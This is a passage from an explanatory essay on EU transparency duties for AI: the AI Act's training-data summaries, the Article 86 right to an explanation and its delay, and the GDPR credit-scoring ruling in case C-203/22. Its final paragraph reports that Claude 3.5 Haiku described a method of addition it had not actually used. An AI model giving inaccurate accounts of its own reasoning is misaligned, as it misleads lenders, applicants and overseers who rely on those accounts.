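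The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these summaries says they should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. A provider must describe its datasets, name the crawlers that collected web pages, and list the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped. For small and medium-sized companies, the list covers the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The required detail varies with the type of source, partly to protect trade secrets.

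This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A newspaper could use a summary to see whether a provider had scraped its website heavily. The summary wouldn't show whether a particular article had affected an answer or why a bank had refused someone a loan.

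A different part of the Act gives people the right to an explanation of an individual decision. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. A person can ask the organisation for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if another company built the model. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that people need such explanations to detect errors or discrimination and to challenge unfair outcomes.

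The right in Article 86 has no practical effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses relevant to Article 86, which include employment, education and credit. *Omnibus VII* (2025), a Commission presentation that the Council of the European Union circulated while the amendment was still a proposal, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

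Some people may have to wait longer, because the amended Act applies the rules to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

People can already use a separate right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, summarises a dispute that began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and another asked the Court of Justice what such information must include.

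In February 2025, the Court ruled that the organisation responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It added that one suitable way to do this might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the organisation claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

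| Duty | Who must provide the information | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public | Content used for training |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using a high-risk system | The person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, as applied in C-203/22 | Organisation responsible for the personal data | The person whose data it used | The procedure actually applied to those data |

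Article 86 applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. The duty to publish a training summary is separate from the duty to explain a decision under Article 86 or the GDPR, so meeting one doesn't satisfy the other.

Under the Court's wording, "actually applied", a plausible story about how a decision might have been made is not enough. The ruling doesn't require a complete mechanistic explanation either. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen points out that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because the explanation has to concern the individual case. An attribution graph with hundreds of features would probably be insufficient for the same reason, even if it were perfectly accurate.

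Suppose a lender gives a language model an applicant's file, and the model recommends a refusal and cites a missed payment. The applicant can check that the file records a missed payment, but the recommendation might have been based on their postcode. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't settle this, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition when it had used another. The lender could learn more by changing items in the file and running the model again. If the missed payment and a low income were each enough for a refusal, changing only one of them wouldn't change the recommendation, so the lender would also need to change items in combination.
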